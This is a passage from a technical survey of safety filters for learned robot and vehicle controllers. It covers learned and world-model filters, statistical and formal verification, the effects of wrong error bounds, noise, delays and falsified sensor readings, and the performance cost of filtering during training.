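The learned filter has the best combination of safety and reward when walking, but the simple filter does surprisingly well. With α = 1, it earned practically the same reward, with about 12 unsafe runs instead of 2. In the push task, the learned filter leads the most cautious simple filter by 38 runs, which could be due to chance. The walking comparison also changes both the filter and how the controller was trained. The learned filter's controller trained with the filter in place, as the theorem on optimal learning under a filter recommends, while the simple filter corrected a controller trained without one.

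However, the simple filter cannot make the robot fall deliberately. Under a strong push, the learned filter gave up balance and made the robot fall away from the protected area, which explains the lower reward. A real humanoid behaved the same way near a stack of boxes, recovering from a light push and falling away from the boxes after a strong one. These hardware tests were demonstrations without failure counts.

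### Safety from camera images

The bag-carrying robot needs another learned component, a world model. An encoder network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z, and a second network predicts the next z from the current one and the robot's action. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier learns to recognise failures from z. The classifier's output replaces the margin l. Nakamura then solves the safety equation using only the world model's predictions, without further robot data. The resulting filter overrides actions that would lead to a spill, even when a person is operating the arm.

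The smooth filter of Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues also belongs to this family. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user change the constraint at run time by supplying an image of what the robot should avoid.

A world model is detailed in that it works from full images, but it is still a low-fidelity model. It can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data, as in the simulated car example of Seo and colleagues. The encoder can also discard information that matters for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that the filter can only distinguish situations that the encoder represents differently. If a full cup and an empty one produce the same z, the filter must either restrict both or risk spilling the full one. More training of the filter can't fix this, but engineers can add the failure labels to the encoder's training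 or give the filter its own encoder.

### Checking a learned filter

The obvious objection to all these filters is that a neural approximation loses the guarantee that made reachability analysis attractive. A network can be accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in one small region, whereas the numerical errors in a grid solution shrink predictably as the grid gets finer.

The most practical reply is to test the finished network in bulk. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N random states from the learned safe set, simulate the learned backup policy from each and count the k runs that fail. They then choose ε so that

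Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, with i running from 0 to k

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. With probability at least 1 − β, at most a share ε of the set is unsafe. If no run fails, about 37,000 runs are enough for ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula, so the test works for machines of any size.

Allowing a few failures can enlarge the assured set. For three simulated cars with nine state variables in total, lowering the assured share of safe states from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the set from 0.56 to 0.81 of the volume.

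This guarantee is strong for the set as a whole but weaker for a machine in use, because the sampled states are spread over the set, while a learned controller that the filter keeps overriding spends much of its time near the boundary. If the unsafe states are concentrated there, the machine will encounter them at a rate far higher than ε.

Formal proofs avoid this weakness by covering every state. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) searches for states where the learned Q-function breaks the conditions for a valid filter, retrains on them, then checks the conditions with conservative bounds. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) give their network the structure of a quadratic-program solver, which makes a formal certificate possible. They report that their filter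 was safer than a conventional predictive filter in numerical tests.

A different kind of proof bounds the residual that DeepReach is only trained to reduce. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton--Jacobi--Isaacs Equations* (2026) does this for the probability of an event within a time T. If a candidate lower bound meets the boundary conditions and has a residual of at most η everywhere inside the region, subtracting ηT makes it a valid lower bound. With η = 0.01 per second and T = 5 seconds, the correction is 0.05. Checking the residual requires interval arithmetic or a fine grid over the whole region, which brings back much of the computation that the network was supposed to avoid.

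Even a perfect proof applies only to the model. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), for example, verifies its safety function against a neural network that learned the machine's behaviour from samples. A physics engine is usually a better model, but it still approximates friction, motor delays and ground contact. The adversary's 50 N push has to account for everything the simulator gets wrong, which is the same role the error bound plays in the grid method.

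Only tests on the real machine can show whether it does. The ten runs without a fall on irregular ground are encouraging, but at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in four. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on their filter alone in a system where failure would be unacceptable.

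## What happens when the error bound is wrong

Under every guarantee so far, the machine stays safe if the model error stays within a certain bound. The main dispute is whether anyone can supply a bound that is both true and small enough to be useful.

The six approaches need different facts about the error, and they get them from different people:

| Approach | What must be true | Who supplies the figure | What the theorem says if it is false |
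|---|---|---|---|
| Safe set computed in advance | The error stays within D(x) | An engineer, or a Gaussian process fitted to measurements | Nothing, unless the bound still holds all along one surface V = α |
| Backup plan at every step | The error is at most ê wherever the filter plans | An engineer, by simulating machines drawn from the learned model | Nothing, and the search may find no plan |
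| Planning with a Gaussian process (strict version) | The error's kernel norm is at most B and the noise at most λ | An engineer's estimate, or simply a β of 2 or 3 | Nothing |
| Learned backup policy | The error stays within βσ at every state and input | Disagreement among networks, multiplied by a chosen β | Nothing |
| Reduced model | The full machine follows the reduced one to within a stated error | A game solved on a fuller model, simulations or test drives | Nothing for a precomputed tracking bound. For a barrier function, the possible violation grows with the mismatch |
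| Filter learned in a simulator | The simulator is right, apart from a bounded disturbance | The engineer who sets the disturbance for training | Nothing about the real machine |

Of these methods, only the barrier function on a reduced model has a guarantee that weakens gradually. In the earlier robot hand example, the margin covers a velocity mismatch of up to 0.2 m/s. If the mismatch is really 0.4 m/s, the theorem still guarantees that the hand goes at most 10 cm past its limit. This helps only if the limit was set at least 10 cm in front of the wall.

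### Brakes that are weaker than the bound allows

Suppose an engineer certifies the braking car for a loss of up to 1 m/s², so the filter counts on at least 4 m/s² of deceleration. At 10 m/s, the filter lets the car coast until it is 12.5 m from a wall and then brakes fully. If the real loss is 2 m/s², the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², and the speed v at the wall is given by

v² = 10² − 2 · 3 · 12.5 = 25

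The car hits the wall at 5 m/s. It needed 16.7 m to stop, so the filter acted 4.2 m, or 0.42 seconds, too late.

More generally, if the real loss exceeds the bound by e m/s², the car hits the wall at 5√e m/s. Because of the square root, a bound that is too low by only 0.1 m/s² still leads to a collision at 1.6 m/s.

The car also can't detect the error in time. While it coasts, its brakes are off and its motion matches the model perfectly. The weakness of the brakes becomes detectable only when the filter applies them, and by then the filter is already commanding maximum braking.

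### Conditions outside the data

An error bound estimated from data reflects the conditions under which the data was collected. Huriot and colleagues measured how changing those conditions affects a safety filter. They trained the filter on images of a simulated car that moved at constant speed and steered exactly as commanded. With a fixed switching threshold, the learned safety value fell below its limit in an average of 1.2 of about 600 steps per run. The average rose to 4.8 steps when they added random steering errors that the training data didn't contain.

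One response is to treat unfamiliar conditions as dangerous, as Seo and colleagues' filter does. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach while the machine is still learning. As the machine collects data, the uncertain regions shrink and the filter permits more actions. In simulations of a cart with a pole and of a walking robot, this cut failures by two orders of magnitude compared with established safe learning methods. The approach still depends on the model's uncertainty being high wherever its predictions are wrong.

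Seo and colleagues consider a system already in an unfamiliar situation, where their filter may take random or overconfident actions. If the filter can't bring the uncertainty back below its threshold, the system halts, which suits a robot arm but not an aircraft.

Bounds can be wrong even when data are plentiful, because the model error is seldom measured directly. Engineers usually have to calculate it from accelerations, which they get by differentiating recorded positions or speeds. Wabersich and colleagues show with data from a Segway that taking differences between successive readings amplifies the noise and gives derivatives with nearly twice the error of those from a smoothed curve. But smoothing also removes some of the real motion, and a sensor that samples at intervals misses motion too fast for its sampling rate.

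### Constants that nobody can measure

The strict guarantees for Gaussian processes depend on B, the assumed limit on the error's RKHS norm. An engineer may know a car's mass to within 5%, but *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that there is no known way to turn such knowledge into a limit on this norm. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, calls the problem largely unsolved and gives it as the reason researchers use a fixed β instead.

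Guessing the norm is risky because the guess can be too low or too high. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested this on algorithms that tune a system by trying only the settings they predict to be safe. With too low a norm, the algorithm tried unsafe settings, although its nominal failure probability was 1%. Such an algorithm can also get stuck if the norm is far too high, because it can't certify any new settings as safe.

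Some of the formulas are also extremely cautious. *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2021) uses

β = √(2B² + 300κ ln³((N + 1)/δ))

where N is the number of data points, δ the permitted failure probability and κ a measure of how much the data could reveal. With N = 100, δ = 0.05 and a modest κ of 1, β is at least 364, whatever the value of B. A standard deviation of 0.2 m/s² in the car's braking would then become a bound of ±73 m/s², about 15 times what the brakes can deliver. The formula of Koller and colleagues is much tighter, which leaves B as the main unknown.

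The choice of error bound affects experimental results as well as proofs. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) ran the same safe controller with several error bounds on a simulated system with one state variable. A bound from 2013 gave the lowest success rate.

Researchers have tried to obtain the missing constants from data:

- Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, address the kernel's settings, such as its length scale, which standard bounds treat as known. They compute a range of plausible settings and a bound that covers all of them. In their experiments it performed significantly better than ordinary Gaussian processes.
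- *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the kernel norm itself and attaches a probability to the estimate.
- *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) offers another estimator, and still describes a concrete norm bound as rarely available in practice.

No estimator can work from measurements alone. Measuring good brake performance at 10 m/s and at 12 m/s doesn't rule out a sharp loss of braking at 11 m/s caused by some vibration. Ruling it out requires an assumption about smoothness, which the kernel norm was supposed to express.

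### Noise without a limit

Many bounds also require a known limit on measurement noise. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) avoids both this limit and the kernel norm by assuming that the unknown error is a random draw from the Gaussian process, but it requires the noise to be Gaussian. According to the paper, the Gaussian noise assumption is restrictive, but knowing an upper limit on the noise is just as demanding.

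With Gaussian noise, any fixed margin will eventually be too small. Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100 drones, each with its own barrier filter, in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*. Two drones collide when they are 0.30 m apart, and the filters are set to keep them 0.70 m apart, which leaves a margin of 0.40 m. The distance readings have a standard deviation of 0.10 m, so the margin covers four standard deviations. The error exceeds the margin in roughly 1 in 100,000 readings, but the swarm takes about 100,000 readings per second, so an error this large occurs about once per second.

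These errors caused no collisions when each lasted only one 10-millisecond control step, because a drone moves at most 8 cm in that time. An error's duration can therefore matter as much as its size.

### Late readings

The same simulation shows the effect of stale information. The drones take turns broadcasting on one channel for 5 milliseconds each, so 100 drones need half a second for a full round. Two drones flying at each other, each at its top speed of 8 m/s, use up the 0.40 m margin in 25 milliseconds.

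The swarm had no collisions without delay, but when delay was added, collisions began once a round took longer than 125 to 175 milliseconds, depending on the size of the swarm. For 100 drones, the limit fell to between 75 and 100 milliseconds when the noise in each reading lasted for the whole round, as it would on a real receiver.

Widening the safety distance to compensate for the delay made collisions more frequent where the drones had to pass through a narrow gap. Predicting each neighbour's current position from its last broadcasts worked better. A simple straight-line prediction let the swarm tolerate rounds 1.4 to 1.7 times as long. But when the delay was short enough to be harmless, prediction errors caused additional collisions, so Mikołajczyk and colleagues recommend using prediction only when necessary.

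Smaller studies have found similar results. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) tested six filters on a simulated humanoid, using noisy or outdated distances to obstacles. The noise sharply increased collisions for a filter that pushes the robot away from obstacles with artificial forces, while a barrier filter's performance stayed fairly stable. The ranking of the filters is preliminary because the study included only a few runs.

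### Late commands

Commands can also take effect late. If the car's brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the filter's command, the car travels another 2 m at 10 m/s before it starts to slow. If the filter commands full braking 10 m from the obstacle, the car therefore hits it at 4.5 m/s. To account for such delays, *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) checks safety at the state the machine will have reached when the command takes effect. Earlier commands already determine the motion until then, so the filter can predict that state if the delay is known and the model is good.

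The filter's computation also takes time. In *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) point out that an input can be safe when the computation starts but unsafe by the time the machine applies it. Their filter starts each computation early enough to allow for the delay. Their proof covers linear systems, and they tested the filter on a simulated spacecraft approach.

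Even with an exact model and instant computation, a filter can intervene too late because it only runs at intervals. Suppose the car's filter checks ten times a second and finds the car 10.01 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. The car can still stop, so the filter lets it coast. At the next check it is 9.01 m away, and full braking now ends in a collision at about 3 m/s.

In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, Borquez (2026) tested a safety filter on a simulated robot that drove at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles under a controller that ignored them. The filter followed the usual reachability rule of taking over at the boundary of the safe set. It had the robot's exact position and an exact model with a correct disturbance bound, but with 0.1 seconds between control updates, only 11 of 100 runs were free of collisions. With 0.2 to 0.4 seconds between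 updates, 5 or 6 were.

The remedy is to switch earlier, by an amount derived from the model. Borquez solves a second, very short game that lasts for one control interval. In this game both the controller and the disturbance try to push the robot out of the safe set:

min over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

The backup policy now takes over in any state from which hostile driving could make the run unsafe. With this rule, 67 of 100 runs were safe at an interval of 0.1 seconds, and between 82 and 86 were safe at the longer intervals. The rule probably did better at longer intervals because it then guards against a longer stretch of hostile driving, although the actual controller never drove that way.

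Borquez acknowledges that failures remain because V is still computed as if the backup policy could change its command continuously. The collisions were shallow. At 0.1 seconds, the ordinary filter's median overlap with an obstacle was 16 mm, less than the 20 mm spacing of the grid used to compute V, so grid error may have contributed. Still, the filter failed even though its model was correct, which suggests that engineers should test at the update rate of the real machine.

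Barrier filters have the same gap between updates. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, close it by requiring h to change more favourably at each update, by an extra

½MΔt

where Δt is the time between updates and M is a limit on how fast the rate of change of h can itself change. Halving the interval halves the extra caution. In simulations of a wheeled robot, this kept the robot safe where an ordinary barrier filter failed. But M is one more constant that someone has to supply.

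### Wrong and falsified sensor readings

A bound on model error doesn't cover errors in measuring the current state. If a car's speedometer shows 9 m/s when the car is doing 10 m/s, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 8.1 m. If braking starts 8.1 m from an obstacle, the car hits the obstacle at 4.4 m/s, even if the braking model is perfect.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, tested deliberately falsified readings on a real quadrotor. An ordinary barrier filter had to keep it within 3 m of the centre of a square along each axis. The filter received two copies of each position and speed, eight readings in all, and the team falsified one position reading in four ways. The quadrotor left the square when they:

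- fixed the reading at 2.5 m,
- scaled it to a quarter of its true value, or
- shifted it by 1.5 m.

It stayed inside when they only added random noise.

The secure filter assumes that at most one reading is false, without knowing which. It leaves out each of the eight readings in turn and checks whether the other seven fit the quadrotor's recent motion. Each set of seven that fits gives a plausible state. Among the inputs that satisfy the barrier condition for all of these states, the filter applies the one closest to the proposed input. With this filter, the quadrotor returned to the square and stayed there under every type of falsification.

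The guarantee needs three more assumptions: the noise in the uncorrupted readings has a known limit, there is always an input that suits every plausible state, and the simple linear model of the quadrotor is exact. Tan and colleagues concede that the second is hard to verify, and in the flights the filter commanded zero velocity whenever it found no such input. The third removes the allowance for model error that the other filters are designed to provide. The test was also easier than a real attack because the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, whereas two independent sensors would disagree slightly even without an attacker.

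### Monitoring and adapting the bound

If the bound can't be known for certain in advance, the machine can compare its predictions with what happens. The check by Fisac and colleagues does this, but it helps only if the error appears before the danger does, and the error caused by weak brakes doesn't. The safe policy that the machine falls back on must also still work. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of adaptive cruise control, shows a run with emergency braking around the time of a jump in the prediction error, but notes that this does not imply that the fallback preserves safety.

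The filter of Huriot and colleagues goes further and adjusts its bound after every step, by a method called adaptive conformal inference. The engineer chooses a target rate α for how often the bound may be too small, and the method keeps a working level α_t that it updates by

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and a lower α_t means a wider bound. Huriot and colleagues use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so each miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. α_t therefore settles where one prediction in five is a miss. Five misses in a row take α_t from 0.2 to zero, and the filter then switches to the backup policy regardless of the prediction.

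This guarantee holds wherever the errors come from. With these settings and a starting level of 0.2, the share of misses over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T, which is 1.7 percentage points over 1,000 steps. But the guarantee limits only the average miss rate, and a single miss can cause a crash.

In practice, the method reduced the number of steps below the safety limit from 4.8 to 1.7 per run in the test with random steering errors. In a harder driving simulation, it reduced them from 140 to between 20 and 54 per 1,000 steps, depending on α. Both counts use the filter's own learned safety value, so they don't directly measure collisions.

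Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, aim for a guarantee at every step. Their barrier filter starts with a wide margin that is known to be sufficient and switches to a smaller margin c only after c has passed a statistical test. After each step, the filter measures how far the barrier function h fell short of its predicted value. It then updates a score E, which starts at 1:

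E ← E · (1 + λ(α − Z))

where Z is 1 if the shortfall exceeded c and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, each success multiplies the score by 1.05 and each failure by 0.55. If c is inadequate, meaning that the chance of a failure is at least α at every step, the score can't rise on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. A margin can pass after 62 successes in a row, and the filter may check the score as often as it likes without weakening the test.

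A pass shows only that the risk was below α earlier. To use the smaller margin now, the filter needs a limit on how much the risk could have risen since then. The method therefore replaces one unknown bound with two others, a margin that is always sufficient and a limit on how fast conditions change. Both may be easier to set generously, because the always-sufficient margin is needed only until the data justify a smaller one.

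Trakas and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated robot in a maze, permitting a 30% risk at each step that the shortfall would exceed the margin. The risk exceeded 30% at some point in 99.5% of runs with adaptive conformal inference and in none with the new method. The new method's least cautious version cut the average margin to about half of the initial one. However, a per-step limit of 30% gives only a weak guarantee over a whole run. The theorem's limit on the probability of having left the safe set is already above 97% ten steps after a smaller margin could first come into use.

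### Calibrating on held-out data

Ordinary conformal prediction sets the bound once, from errors on held-out data. The bound can be too wide to be useful, as it was in Wang and colleagues' pendulum example despite 5,000 held-out samples. The guarantee also no longer holds once the filter's interventions lead the machine to states unlike those in the held-out data.

Tabbara and colleagues avoid the first problem by calibrating on whole runs of the finished filter. If k of N runs fail, the share of runs that are safe follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. For example, 100 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that at least 97% of future runs will be safe. This guarantee requires that the starting states are independent and come from the same distribution as in service, and that neither the machine nor its surroundings change afterwards.

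If the runs take place on the real machine, this method needs no bound on the model error, because every run already includes the true error. But showing with the same confidence that at least 99.9% of runs are safe takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

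## What filtering costs in performance and optimality

A safety filter can satisfy every constraint and still make a machine worse at its task. Wendl and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that reachability analysis on low-fidelity models and safety filters "lack optimality guarantees", so a learner using them may not find the best safe behaviour. Three months earlier, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proved that a filtered learner can find it. The two claims are compatible because the proof requires a perfect filter, which a low-fidelity model doesn't yield.

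Filtering can reduce performance in three ways:

- The filter forbids states and inputs that are in fact safe, and the best behaviour may need them.
- The machine carries out a different input from the one the learner proposed, so the learner gets misleading feedback about its own proposals.
- Control chatters between the learner and the filter near a constraint.

### The optimality theorem

Let S* be the largest safe set, and let U_safe(x) be the set of inputs that are certain to keep the next state in S* from state x. A perfect filter φ returns the proposed input unchanged if it is in U_safe(x), and otherwise replaces it with any input in U_safe(x), not necessarily the closest.

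Suppose the learner earns a reward r at each step and discounts later rewards by γ. The best long-run reward J on the filtered machine satisfies

J(x) = max over u in U of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γE[J(x′)] }

where x′ is the state that follows the filtered input. As u runs through all possible inputs, φ(x, u) runs through exactly the inputs in U_safe(x). The equation is therefore the same as

J(x) = max over v in U_safe(x) of { r(x, v) + γE[J(x′)] }

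This is the equation for the best controller that never leaves S*. Because of the discount, it has only one solution, so the best filtered learner does exactly as well as the best safe controller. An algorithm that reliably finds the optimum on ordinary problems also finds it with the filter in place, since the filtered system is itself an ordinary learning problem.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that every training episode starts in S*, and that the machine, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. A filter that updates its error bound during training, like the one Fisac and colleagues used in flight, violates the last assumption. The learning algorithm must also keep trying enough different inputs, and the theorem gives no upper bound on how long learning takes.

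The accompanying experiments used a simulated robot car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a wall. The car had 40 to 72 sensor readings, too many for a grid-based method, so the filters relied on a learned backup policy. One, a rollout-based filter, checked up to 100 steps ahead and counted a near standstill as safe.

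With this filter, the car never violated a constraint in five training runs per task. A value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either unfiltered algorithm, soft actor-critic or Constrained Policy Optimization. The filtered learners' final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the learner with the rollout filter improved fastest and earned the highest reward, probably because a car that tries to go fast there would keep hitting the wall without the filter.

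These results are consistent with the theorem, but they don't test it with a low-fidelity model. The rollout filter made its predictions in the same simulator that served as the real world, so it had no model error. Training its backup policy took 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for each task, and the violation counts exclude the backup policy's training. The experiments also compare the filtered learners with other algorithms rather than with the true optimum, which is unknown for these tasks.

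### How permissive a coarse filter can be

A filter built from a coarse model almost never meets the theorem's condition, because its error bound would have to be exactly right at the edge of the safe set. A barrier filter fails the condition even with an exact model. In the earlier example, the barrier filter made the car brake at 3 m/s² when it was 12 m from the obstacle, although the car could have coasted for another 2 m.

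However, the proof still works for an imperfect filter if the word "best" changes its meaning. Nothing in the two equations depends on S* being the largest safe set. For any fixed filter that keeps the machine safe, the learner can reach the best performance possible with the inputs that can come out of the filter. A coarse filter therefore has an optimality guarantee too, but a weaker one. The loss is the difference

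J*(x) − J_φ(x)

between the best safe performance and the best performance under that particular filter.

This loss depends on the task as much as on the model. Suppose the braking car is travelling at 10 m/s and has to reach an obstacle 25 m ahead and stop there in the least time. On a dry road, it can coast for 15 m and brake at 5 m/s², which takes 3.5 seconds. With an error bound of 1 m/s², the filter makes it start slowing earlier, and the manoeuvre takes 3.75 seconds. With a bound of 3 m/s², it takes 5 seconds. If the task never brings the car within 25 m of an obstacle at that speed, neither bound slows it down. By contrast, the tracking bound that closed the 1 m corridor made the task impossible.

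Some apparent conservatism is necessary for safety. If the road is sometimes wet and the car can't detect when, every safe controller has to start braking at 12.5 m. The filter loses performance only to the extent that its bound covers errors that never happen or that a better-informed controller could have detected.

### Measuring needless interventions

Nobody can compute this loss for a large machine, because that would require knowing the largest safe set. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as how often the filter intervenes or how far it changes the input. Eisele and colleagues build such a measure into training by rewarding their learned filter for every step in the safe region and penalizing it for the size of its output. The output is small when the filter leaves most inputs available.

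Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, prove a limit on how restrictive their filter is. The filter predicts the state after the proposed input and draws N random plans from there. If at least one of them is safe, the filter accepts the input and stores the safest plan as a backup. If none is, it continues with the plan it stored earlier. Suppose that

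N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

If the filter draws enough plans at each step, an intervention implies, with probability at least 1 − β, that at most a fraction ε of the plans it could have drawn were safe. For ε = 10% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the filter needs 757 plans per step.

Park and colleagues placed a simulated robot at every point of a fine grid among obstacles, always with the same speed and heading, and counted the points where the filter intervened. They compared two ways of sampling plans. The cross-entropy method samples around a single average plan, while Stein variational MPC keeps 12 plans that repel each other, so it can explore routes on both sides of an obstacle.

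| Plans per step | ε | Interventions, Stein variational | Interventions, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 379 | 20% | 4,717 | 5,794 |
| 757 | 10% | 4,672 | 5,730 |
| 7,569 | 1% | 4,549 | 5,601 |

Sampling 20 times as many plans reduced interventions by less than 4%, but the better sampling method reduced them by about 18%. With 757 plans, the cross-entropy filter intervened at a minimum of 1,058 points where the other filter found a safe plan. In a full run, the robot with the cross-entropy filter got stuck and never reached its goal.

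Both filters satisfy the guarantee with the same ε, so the guarantee is a poor indicator of how many safe inputs a filter blocks. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how the filter draws its plans and isn't an absolute measure.

The Stein variational filter was also tested on a learned controller for simulated vehicles at an intersection. With five vehicles, 15 of 100 test cases ended in a collision without the filter and none with it. The filter intervened in 38 cases, so at least 23 of them would have ended without a collision anyway. With three vehicles, there were 4 collisions without the filter, and the filter intervened in 8 cases. The filter had an exact model in all these tests, so a coarse model would probably cause more needless interventions.

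### When the machine does something else

Even a perfectly permissive filter can make learning harder. At 12 m from the obstacle, the barrier filter replaces any proposal weaker than braking at 3 m/s² with braking at 3 m/s², so coasting, accelerating and braking gently all lead to the same next state and reward. If braking at 4 m/s² would earn more, a learner that proposes coasting cannot learn this from small changes to its proposal.

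Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the long-run reward of each input, and adjust the controller in the direction in which the estimate rises. Markgraf and colleagues show how aliasing affects two ways of setting up the training:

- If the filter counts as part of the machine, an accurate critic is flat across all the proposals that lead to the same safe input. The learner gets no signal to move towards the safe inputs.
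- If the filter counts as part of the controller, the critic only evaluates safe inputs. But the algorithm then has to differentiate through the filter, and the derivative is zero in the direction that leads straight to the safe inputs.

The best achievable performance is provably the same whether the filter is treated as part of the machine or part of the controller, which agrees with the optimality theorem. Gradient-based learners can still get stuck before they reach it. In a small quadrotor example with the filter as part of the machine, the learner's proposals settled on an unsafe input, and the filtered input was not the best safe one. In experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the controller. When the filter is part of the machine, an inaccurate critic can help, because its errors leave some gradient where an accurate critic would be flat.

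The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every correction:

w‖u_L − u‖²

where u_L is the proposed input, u is the executed one and w is a weight. The car now loses more reward for accelerating than for coasting, so the learner knows which way to go. In principle the penalty doesn't change the optimum, since the best controller can propose safe inputs and never pay it. In practice, a learner that varies its commands at random will sometimes pay it near a constraint, so a large weight keeps the machine further away than necessary.

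### Training with the filter on

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effects of training a learner with a predictive safety filter in place. A simulated quadrotor had to fly a figure-eight in 5 seconds. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure, so the quadrotor could not track it perfectly without violating them. In the filtered runs, the learner was also penalized for the filter's corrections, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan.

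The table shows averages over five training runs and 100 starting states. The highest possible reward was 250.

| | Trained without filter | Without filter, violations penalised | With filter, w = 1 | With filter, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, filter on | 200.2 | 210.3 | 214.1 | 210.7 |
| Reward, filter off | 222.1 | 222.2 | 31.2 | 210.7 |
| Rate of change of inputs | 16.4 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
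| Training steps with a violation | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Time per training step | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 11.6 ms | 13.5 ms |

Adding the filter only after training reduced the first learner's reward by 10%. Some of the original reward came from flying outside the limits, so no safe controller could be expected to keep all of it. Training with the filter recovered more than half of the loss, but simply penalising violations recovered nearly as much. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 14 to 17.

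Filtering during training has much clearer benefits for safety and for the amount of experience needed. Violations nearly disappeared, and the few that remained occurred because the filter used soft constraints to keep its problem solvable. With all the changes in place, the learner needed 2.5 times fewer steps than the standard learner to pass a reward of 200. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so needing fewer steps saves time on a real machine but not necessarily in a fast simulator.

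Removing the filter after such training is risky. With w = 1, the reward fell from 214 to 31, because the learner had come to depend on the corrections. With w = 10, the reward stayed the same, but the quadrotor still violated constraints without the filter.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew the controllers on a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, after training them in simulation. With the filter on during flight, the controller trained with the filter (w = 1) scored 316 out of 375, the one trained with a penalty for violations scored 312, and the one trained with neither scored 264. Including the constraints in training therefore improves performance greatly, but whether this is done with a filter or a penalty matters less.

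The training gain over the unpenalised learner was larger on the real quadrotor than in simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that this was because the real filter was more conservative and so changed more of the learner's commands. Its error bound had to grow from 0.0205 to 0.0515. The new bound was less than half of the largest error they measured, 0.1267, which they did not use because the data contained many outliers. Covering that error would have made the filter even more restrictive.

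### Jerky switching near constraints

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure chattering by how fast the inputs change over a run:

√( Σ ‖(u_k − u_{k−1})/Δt‖² )

A command that flips between two values at every step gets a high score, even if each correction is small. As the table shows, training with the filter and a correction weight of 10 lowered this score by 77% in simulation. A weight of 100 lowered it slightly further, to 3.0, but the reward fell to 202. On the real quadrotor, the score dropped from 237 to 154 with a weight of 10. The learner penalised for violations did slightly better, at 144.

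The filter can also reduce chattering. In these tests, it estimated the learner's next proposal and kept the first two planned inputs, instead of only the first, close to the learner's proposals. This worked for every learner and added little computation.

If the reward doesn't penalize jerky commands, a controller that switches rapidly along the boundary can be optimal, so this chattering is consistent with the optimality theorem. Engineers who want smooth motion have to build smoothness into the reward or the filter.

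### Controllers that never met the filter

Retraining with the filter isn't always possible. Many robot arms now run policies that imitate recorded human demonstrations, and those recordings contain no filter interventions. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested such a policy on a real arm that sorted blocks while a person reached into the same space. Without a filter, the policy completed the task in 77% of 30 runs but broke the safety rule in 67% of time steps.

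A barrier filter pushed a robot arm away from a person's hand, often into positions that the policy's training demonstrations didn't cover. The policy then had trouble recovering, and its success rate dropped to 43%. Römer and colleagues' own filter only slows or stops the arm along its intended path. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs still resemble the demonstrations when the arm slows down. With this filter, the policy completed 80% of runs without breaking the safety rule.

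So the smallest correction to a command isn't always the least harmful to the task. But braking along the path works because people move out of the way. In front of a fixed obstacle, the arm would stay where it is, and Römer and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### How SOOPER works

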